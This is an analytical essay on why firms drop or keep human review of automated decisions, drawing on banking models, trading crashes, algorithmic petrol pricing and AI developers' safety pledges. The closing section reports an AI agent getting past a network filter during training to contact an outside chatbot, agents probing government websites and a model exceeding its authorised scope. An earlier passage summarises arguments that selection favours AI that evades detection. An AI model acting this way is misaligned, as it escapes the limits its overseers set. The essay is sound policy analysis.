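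*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers pay taxes and social contributions on human labour but few equivalent costs on AI. This can distort the choice between them. Suppose a firm pays £2 to have a person check a decision, and 50p of that is tax. The check costs society £1.50. If it prevents £1.80 of losses, the firm will drop it, even though society would gain 30p from keeping it.

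*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives speed as another reason fully automated systems may outcompete those with a human in the loop. The advantage of speed depends heavily on the decision. A trader may lose a deal in milliseconds, but a mortgage applicant can usually wait a day, and courts do not compete for customers by sentencing people faster.

Even a firm willing to pay for review may be unable to get enough of it. Ten officers who can each check 100 files a day can cover 1,000 decisions. If the software starts making 10,000 a day, they can check only one in ten. The software company whose pull requests outgrew its reviewers had this problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. But a firm that can pick out the riskiest tenth may lose little by leaving the rest unread, so review may still be useful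 when people can't check every decision.

### Selection without a plan

Firms may move towards delegation even if their managers never do these calculations. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms often can't know which choice will maximise profit, but those that happen to make profits survive. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be driving, though none of them had chosen it for its petrol stations. Firms also copy successful competitors, sometimes without knowing why they succeeded.

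Selection through growth alone can be slow. Suppose banks without reviewers make 10% of all loans and grow by 8% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The banks without reviewers would need about 78 years to reach half the market, or about 16 if they grew by 20% a year. Imitation can be much faster, because a bank can drop its reviewers in a week.

Competition also favours firms that have been profitable so far, even if their profits were due to luck. Suppose banks that stop using human review each face a 2% risk of ruin every year. After five years, about 90% of them are still in business, and they may have grown faster than banks that kept review. Their success would encourage others to copy them before the risk became obvious.

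*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends this reasoning from firms to AI systems. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy those that people adopt. Hendrycks expects people to check the systems carefully at first, then remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without a correction.

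Removing oversight of a machine with a good record can be sensible. If a reviewer checks 3,000 decisions and finds no errors, the machine's error rate is probably below 0.1%. If each error costs £1,000, checking then saves at most about £1 per decision. But this assumes the reviewer would have noticed any errors.

Hendrycks also makes a stronger claim, that selection will favour AI systems that behave selfishly, meaning they spread in ways that harm people, whether or not the systems have intentions. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but they don't establish that selfish ones will, because that depends on what buyers reward.

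One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests a more hopeful result. Internet Explorer died out because users found it slow, unreliable and insecure, so selection improved web browsers. Users could see those faults and suffered from them. Selection is more likely to favour harmful systems when buyers can't see the harm or someone else bears it. He also accepts that coordination could prevent this kind of selection, although he thinks it would have to be unprecedented.

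The first firms to gain from AI may still employ many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. This fits the experiments in which people with a machine usually did better than people alone.

### When competition preserves the reviewer

Several forces push the other way, and they can be added to the original condition. Let ℓ be the share of the harm to others that the firm expects to pay for, v the extra amount that customers will pay for a reviewed decision, and d the business that the firm loses through delay. A profit-seeking firm keeps the reviewer if

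r + d < p + ℓh + v

With the original figures and no delay or customer premium, ℓ must be more than one third to change the bank's decision. Liability can raise ℓ that far if enough victims claim. If only one in five victims discovers the harm and receives full compensation, ℓ is 20%, which is too low. Courts would then have to award those victims more than about 1.7 times the harm they suffered.

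In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026), firms pay experts to check AI output where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defence. They use the output unchecked where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. Firms also check too little because checking produces tools and knowledge that help other firms. The paper doesn't test these predictions. Liability could also lead firms to keep a useless reviewer, if courts accept the presence of a person as evidence that the firm took care.

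Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. Suppose the bank is liable for all £3 of harm, so it has a good reason to review. If it then buys insurance against that harm at a fixed premium, it loses that reason. An insurer could restore it by offering a discount for reviewed loans. The bank would need more than £1 per loan to make review worthwhile, and the insurer would save £3 in claims, so a discount between £1 and £3 could benefit both. But the insurer has to verify that the reviews are real, and if that costs more than £2 per loan, no discount can benefit both.

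Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete on their ability to guarantee results and pay for failures. This would favour firms with large reserves and good checkers, and the authors warn that a few such firms might come to dominate.

Customers will pay for human review only if they can tell which firms do it. If they can't, a firm can advertise review, skip it and undercut the honest firms. Economists call this a lemons market, after the trade in used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Catalini and colleagues suggest tamper-proof records that would let a firm prove that a person approved the output. These records would expose a firm that has no reviewers, but not one whose reviewers rubber-stamp the output, as reportedly happened at Cigna.

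Some customers value human involvement. Customers of the European savings bank followed AI investment advice more often when a banker had the final say on it. But the person harmed by a decision is often not the customer. Employers, not the applicants they reject, buy hiring software, and a borrower who is refused a loan has no business to withdraw from the lender. In such cases v may be close to zero even though h is large.

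### The cost of fitting and checking the machine

Firms also keep people because replacing them can be expensive. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* examines this for computer vision, software that interprets images. In its example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredient quality. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a suitable system would cost. If the system cost a hypothetical $140,000 a year, a bakery would need about 49 bakers to break even.

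Brookings estimates that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks in the American economy goes to work that is technically possible and worthwhile to automate. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the economy-wide share could reach 88%. The estimates use 2022 wages and don't cover language models. Those models can do many tasks without a custom-built system, so the cost barrier is probably lower for office work now.

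The cost of fitting software to a task mainly protects the job of the person who does the task. Once a bank has paid to fit software to its loans, that cost doesn't change how much it saves by dropping the reviewer. But a small bank that can't afford to adapt a general system to its own borrowers may need an officer to correct the results.

Checking the output has a cost of its own. Catalini and colleagues divide tasks according to whether a machine can do them more cheaply than a person and whether the firm can afford to check the result:

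| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": machines work and people check | "Runaway risk": firms are tempted to use unchecked output |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan": people do the work | "Pure tacit": people do the work, and nobody can check it cheaply |

The most a firm will pay for checking is p + ℓh in the condition above, so greater liability moves tasks from the right column to the left.

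When checking a machine's work is expensive, a firm may still prefer to use a person. Suppose a person can do a job for £20, including the cost of their mistakes. A machine does it for 10p, but checking its work costs £25, and leaving it unchecked costs the firm £30 in expected losses. The firm will keep the person. The danger arises when most of the loss falls on others, making the unchecked machine cheapest for the firm.

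In the model, the cost of checking is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A computer program that fails at once is therefore much cheaper to check than a business strategy that takes years to fail. The formula seems to combine the expert's working time with the wait for the outcome. A loan officer may need only ten minutes to check a three-year loan, and the bank doesn't pay them to wait for the result. The model includes the waiting time because somebody bears the risk until the outcome is known, but that risk is closer to p than to r.

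Automation can itself raise the cost of checking. Experts learn by doing routine work, which is also the work that firms automate first. In the model, expertise eventually becomes proportional to the time people spend on routine work and practice. If routine work falls from 60% of their time to 20%, and practice stays at 10%, expertise falls from 70 units to 30. At the same wage, a £2 check would then cost about £4.67, more than the £4 of losses it prevents. By then, dropping the check would be right for society as well, because nobody had trained the people who could have done it cheaply. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, since the juniors it trains can leave for a rival.

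Firms can also use one AI to check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if both AIs miss the same errors. But in Anthropic's test, the AI classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so a firm would do better to measure both kinds of check than to assume that the human one is safer.

### If every firm does the same

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about the combined effect of many firms handing decisions to machines. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. American consumers account for about 70% of national spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if each AI system did what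 its owner wanted. They call this gradual disempowerment.

In the review model, each decision would slightly reduce human influence, a harm to others that no court would compensate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar point about the loss of dignity at work and of control over one's life. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through small, apparently sensible decisions to save time or money.

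Kulveit and colleagues argue that people whom the economy no longer needs would have to rely on the state for protection just as it stopped needing them. They compare this with oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and often become less responsive to them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people would be unable to afford land, energy or food while the economy boomed.

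In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats technology as the main cause of social change and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, resist and perhaps fight over AI, which could slow or reverse its spread. Flint's residents, for example, got their city to abandon a tool for finding defective pipes even though it worked well. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail, so the objection is partly justified. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and he warns that it could itself be very disruptive.

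*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company through which AI agents could bear liability, replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The disagreement is over whether voting would still give people power over governments that didn't need them for anything else. Oil states are imperfect evidence, because many had weak institutions before they had oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

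Others argue that growth would make people cheap to look after, so even a small share of a huge economy would keep them comfortable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that people would become cheap to satisfy, but argues that they need land and energy, and AI systems might outbid them for these. In its model, the gains from trading with people disappear once AI no longer depends on them. If some people still control the AI, the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

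The hardest part of the argument to support is that people would lose their influence permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to depend on machines and also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. A bank that drops its loan officers can hire new ones next year if trained people are still available and its customers or the government insist on it. After a generation without loan officers, hiring them would be much harder, but people could train new ones if they still had the power to make banks pay for it.

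## Where have firms handed decisions to machines, and what followed?

Securities trading is a good case for studying how competition affects human decision-making, because firms there compete on speed, automated early and left detailed records. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Trading in shares, bonds, currencies and futures is now almost entirely electronic.

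Many of those people were market makers, who stand ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn money from the gap, called the spread, which is part of what everyone else pays to trade. If a market maker buys a share at £9.99 and sells it at £10.01, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them again loses £20. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade without a person approving each order, had taken over market making on most exchanges.

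Trading became much cheaper over this period, but automation wasn't the only possible reason. In 2001, American exchanges also began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which allowed narrower spreads. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used a New York Stock Exchange change that made algorithmic trading easier, introduced for different shares at different times in 2003, to isolate the effect of automation. Spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies, which is good evidence that automation itself saved investors money. Competition helped pass on the savings, because investors can choose whichever market maker offers the best price.

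### Racing to react first

Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.01, and public news then makes it worth £10.05. Every trading firm's computer receives the news at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 4p a share at the market maker's expense. This is called latency arbitrage, and market makers widen their spreads to cover the losses.

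Ordinary market data leave out messages that arrive too late, so researchers couldn't see these races directly. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones. Among the 100 largest companies, each company's shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

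The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about half a basis point (0.005%), or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Market makers' spreads cost a little over £3 on the same trade, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Their worldwide estimate of $5 billion a year is less certain, since it extrapolates from nine weeks in one city. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) finds similar opportunities in America, averaging 68 a day for each of 120 shares between 2010 and 2023, but it counts price movements that could start a race, so its figure isn't comparable with theirs.

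*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy faster equipment or lose to those that do, and when all of them buy it, none gains an advantage. The banks in the earlier example had the same problem, because slower banks lost applicants. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a firm that had someone approve each order would lose every race.

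Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come before the race reached this speed. Aquilina and colleagues date it mainly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and firms were still measuring the race in thousandths of a second around 2011. The timing suggests that investors gained a great deal when machines replaced people and much less, if anything, when fast machines replaced slightly slower ones.

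A common rule could end the race for speed without returning trading decisions to people. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. Getting an order in a millionth of a second earlier would rarely matter, so firms would have little reason to pay for the extra speed.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the algorithm was to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly the sale went through.

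That instruction was flawed because high volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many willing buyers. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If volume then rose to 40,000 because trading firms were passing the same contracts among themselves, the target would rise to 3,600.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy (2010), head of the exchange company CME, told a Senate committee that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

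Many individual shares kept falling after that. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, took place at prices at least 60% above or below their level a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m., just over half an hour after the algorithm had started.

High-frequency traders got much of the blame for the crash. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms didn't cause it but made prices more volatile. In the published version, they emphasise that the firms' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell. High-frequency and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

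The 2010 crash is weak evidence about competition. The mutual fund wasn't in a race, and it could have set its algorithm to stop selling below a certain price. Markets also crashed when people did most of the trading. In October 1987, American shares lost over a fifth of their value in a day and didn't recover within the hour. Automation probably sped up both the fall and the recovery in 2010.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

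Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, also had a failure on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new software to let its customers join a trading programme that started that morning. The software reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on the old function, which kept buying and selling because Knight had moved the counter that used to stop it.

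Knight Capital's trading system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with another trading company the year after the loss.

Staff were supervising the system throughout and could intervene. It had sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, partly because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display that limit, and no automatic control stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers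 where it worked, which turned on the old function on those servers too.

A person could have prevented this earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation might have revealed the missed server, but Knight didn't require one. As with the plans and commands of coding agents, people were much better placed to check what the machine was about to do than to catch its mistakes as it made them. Once trading started, an automatic limit would have been more useful than another person watching the screen.

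Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones, but Knight itself bore a loss that a cheap check could have prevented. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation of why firms drop human checks, which is that other people bear the harm. Knight's managers seem to have underestimated a rare risk. They had a warning in October 2011, when the firm mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems had similar ones.

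Competition may have contributed. The SEC approved the new trading programme on 3 July, so firms that wanted to take part from the first day had less than a month to finish preparing. But the SEC didn't say in its order that Knight was in a hurry, and the old function had been on Knight's servers for nine years.

American rules already required firms like Knight to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that exceed a set financial limit. The chief executive must also certify the controls every year. The rules don't require a person to examine each order, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. Instead, machines check the orders and a named person is accountable for whether the checks work, which is quite different from Colorado's approach to decisions about jobs and loans. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure, so a signature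 doesn't guarantee that the controls work.

### Stopping the whole market

A trading firm that paused to think during a crash could lose money to rivals that kept trading. A circuit breaker removes this disadvantage by halting trading for everyone at once. The earlier condition for keeping a reviewer includes the business a firm loses through delay, and a halt reduces that loss to roughly zero.

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the previous year's crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version of the limits for individual shares, a five-minute halt after a 10% move within five minutes. Fortune's *Shut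 down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) explains a later system, which prevents trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes. If a share's price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

The current market-wide rules came into use for the first time in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | When the index had fallen 7% | Change by the close, from the previous close |
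|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. When the SEC made the rules permanent, it agreed in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, but it found the evidence on volatility inconclusive.

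The SEC's caution seems right, because nobody knows how prices would have moved on those days without a halt. On three of the four days, the market closed lower than when trading stopped, but the bad news may have justified lower prices, so the declines don't show that the halts failed. In 1997, when the circuit breakers stopped trading for the first time, prices resumed falling when trading reopened half an hour later and soon reached the next limit.

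Circuit breakers can also worsen a sell-off if traders rush to sell before trading halts. China introduced them on 4 January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%, and they ended trading early that day and again on 7 January. The regulator suspended them after four days. The two limits were so close together that the first halt may have prompted traders to sell before the second.

The length of a trading pause determines what people can do during it. In 2010, a five-second pause was long enough for new orders to arrive, but too short for anyone to find out why prices were falling. In 15 minutes, a trader can read the news, check for faulty software and decide whether to withdraw an order. During the 2020 halts, exchanges and regulators kept a conference call open until trading resumed. The halts gave people time to make decisions, but there is no good measurement of whether those decisions were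 better.

### Petrol stations that match every cut

Investors usually gained when machines took over securities trading. Automated pricing, however, may hurt customers even when it does exactly what its owner wants.

In Germany, petrol stations must report their prices publicly, so software can follow every rival's price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on that study, give details in a 2023 article with the same title. Software companies say most stations let the algorithm set prices without human intervention.

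No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such shifts happened within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a given station would. They chose this measure because a brand's headquarters often helps pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the difference between a station's price and its costs) by about 15%.

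The increase came only at stations with nearby competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This pattern suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had simply become better at judging what drivers would pay.

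A simple calculation shows how faster reactions could do this. Suppose a station sells 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €120 in a 12-hour day. If it cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 200 litres an hour until its rival matches the cut, then 100 again.

| Rival matches the cut | Station's profit for the day |
|---|---|
| After 6 hours | €144 |
| After 3 hours | €120 |
| After 1 hour | €104 |
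| At once | €96 |

The price cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than three hours to notice. If both stations have fast software, neither gains by cutting its price, and drivers keep paying the extra 2 cents. Assad and colleagues found similar behaviour. Where every station had adopted such software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

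The evidence is strong for a study that could not observe adoption directly. Its main weakness is that a brand's headquarters might have changed something else about its stations at the same time. There is also no direct evidence that any company intended to keep prices high, and we don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which could have coordinated their prices through a common supplier.

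### When only one shop is fast

Prices can rise even if only one firm has fast software and nobody colludes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers that change prices at different speeds. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, they wrote that among five large American retailers, some updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less.

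When one firm can change its prices faster than its rival, both can end up charging more than if they moved at the same speed, even though they appear to be competing. Take two shops with no costs, each of which sells 24 − 4p + 3r items, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each does best at £4.80. Now suppose one shop can see the other's price and react at once. Its most profitable price is £3 plus 37.5% of the slower shop's price. The slower shop knows that its rival will follow each £1 cut with a cut of about 38p, so cutting its price wins fewer customers than it would if both set prices at the same time.

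| | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices together | £4.80 | £4.80 | £92 | £92 |
| One reacts at once | £5.74 | £5.15 | £95 | £106 |

The faster shop charges less than its rival, but customers of both pay more. Both shops also earn more, so neither has a reason to object.

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show that the effect can be larger if the fast firm also commits to a rule. Its algorithm could undercut the rival at once whenever the rival's price falls below a certain level, and leave prices high otherwise. A rival that cares only about today's profit would then raise its price. In some cases, customers would be worse off than if the two firms had formed a cartel. These results are theoretical and depend on the fast firm changing its rule rarely enough for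 the threat to work.

The same paper cites a study by Byrne and colleagues (2025) of a petrol retailer that could no longer react quickly to rivals because of a legal settlement. The study found that differences in pricing speed raised prices. Human review is therefore an awkward remedy, because a firm that had to wait for a manager to approve each price would become the slow shop in the example. A limit on how often firms can change prices would avoid this if it applied to all of them, as a circuit breaker applies to every trader.

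A manager would also have little reason to override a price that earns the firm more money. The bank's reviewer in the earlier examples could catch mistakes that hurt both the bank and its customers, but here the high price benefits the firm, so the customer has to rely on competition law. Clark and Ershov point out that most such laws target communication between firms, and algorithms can keep prices high without it. They suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets for rules that punish price cuts.

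### Bringing people back to customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of the company's customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and would add about $40 million to that year's profit.

Klarna later partly reversed its decision. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. It started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. This is better described as selective automation than as a return to human service.

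In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

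Competition may have helped persuade Klarna to bring people back. Customers notice bad service and can leave, whereas a driver can't tell why every petrol station nearby charges the same high price. But Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to advertise first its savings and then its concern for quality. It didn't publish figures that would let outsiders check how much quality had fallen. At Commonwealth Bank, union pressure is at least as good an explanation as customer pressure.

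We can't judge from two cases how often firms regret automating. Reversals by well-known companies make news, but a firm that replaces its call centre and is happy with the result rarely does.

### Competition among AI developers

Aquilina and colleagues, Assad and colleagues, and Brown and MacKay measure costs, margins and prices, but not whether firms that face stronger competition have people review fewer decisions. The 2026 study of the software company whose pull requests outgrew its reviewers' capacity did measure review. However, it covered only one company, and managers there had set a target for output, so the study can't show what competition contributed.

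AI developers have said publicly how their rivals affect their decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

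This is a clear example of a firm citing competition as its reason for weakening a safeguard, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. But a company that simply wanted to keep earning money would have reason to give the same explanation. The pledge also concerned whether to continue development, not how closely people check each decision along the way.

Anthropic has also handed more of its research to its AI, Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure needs independent checking. Even if it is accurate, competition may not be the cause, because Claude improved over those six months and a company with no rivals would also give more work to a better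 and cheaper researcher.

Events later in the year suggest that a company can stop on its own despite competition. In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had triggered the pause by getting past a network filter during training and sending questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

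OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to stop. It may have expected to bear much of the harm from another incident itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, in which case pausing was in its own interest. A short pause also sets a company back much less than an open-ended one, so we can't infer from OpenAI's decision how long a company would hold back while its competitors moved ahead.

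On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, as we would expect if hosting evaluators harms a company much less than falling behind does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had, on its own, delayed a model over safety concerns.

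Leading companies may sincerely want a common rule that lets them all slow down safely, like the two banks that would both have preferred compulsory review. They could also benefit from a rule that keeps smaller rivals from catching up, and their statements fit both explanations.

Stock exchanges can stop trading for everyone because their rules bind every firm that trades on them, but AI developers have no equivalent. Six technology companies signed an agreement with the White House on 29 September, but it is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors, not the pace of development. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might also breach competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they sell. A government that wanted to permit such an agreement would need a way to check that the companies were using the extra time to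 make their systems safer.
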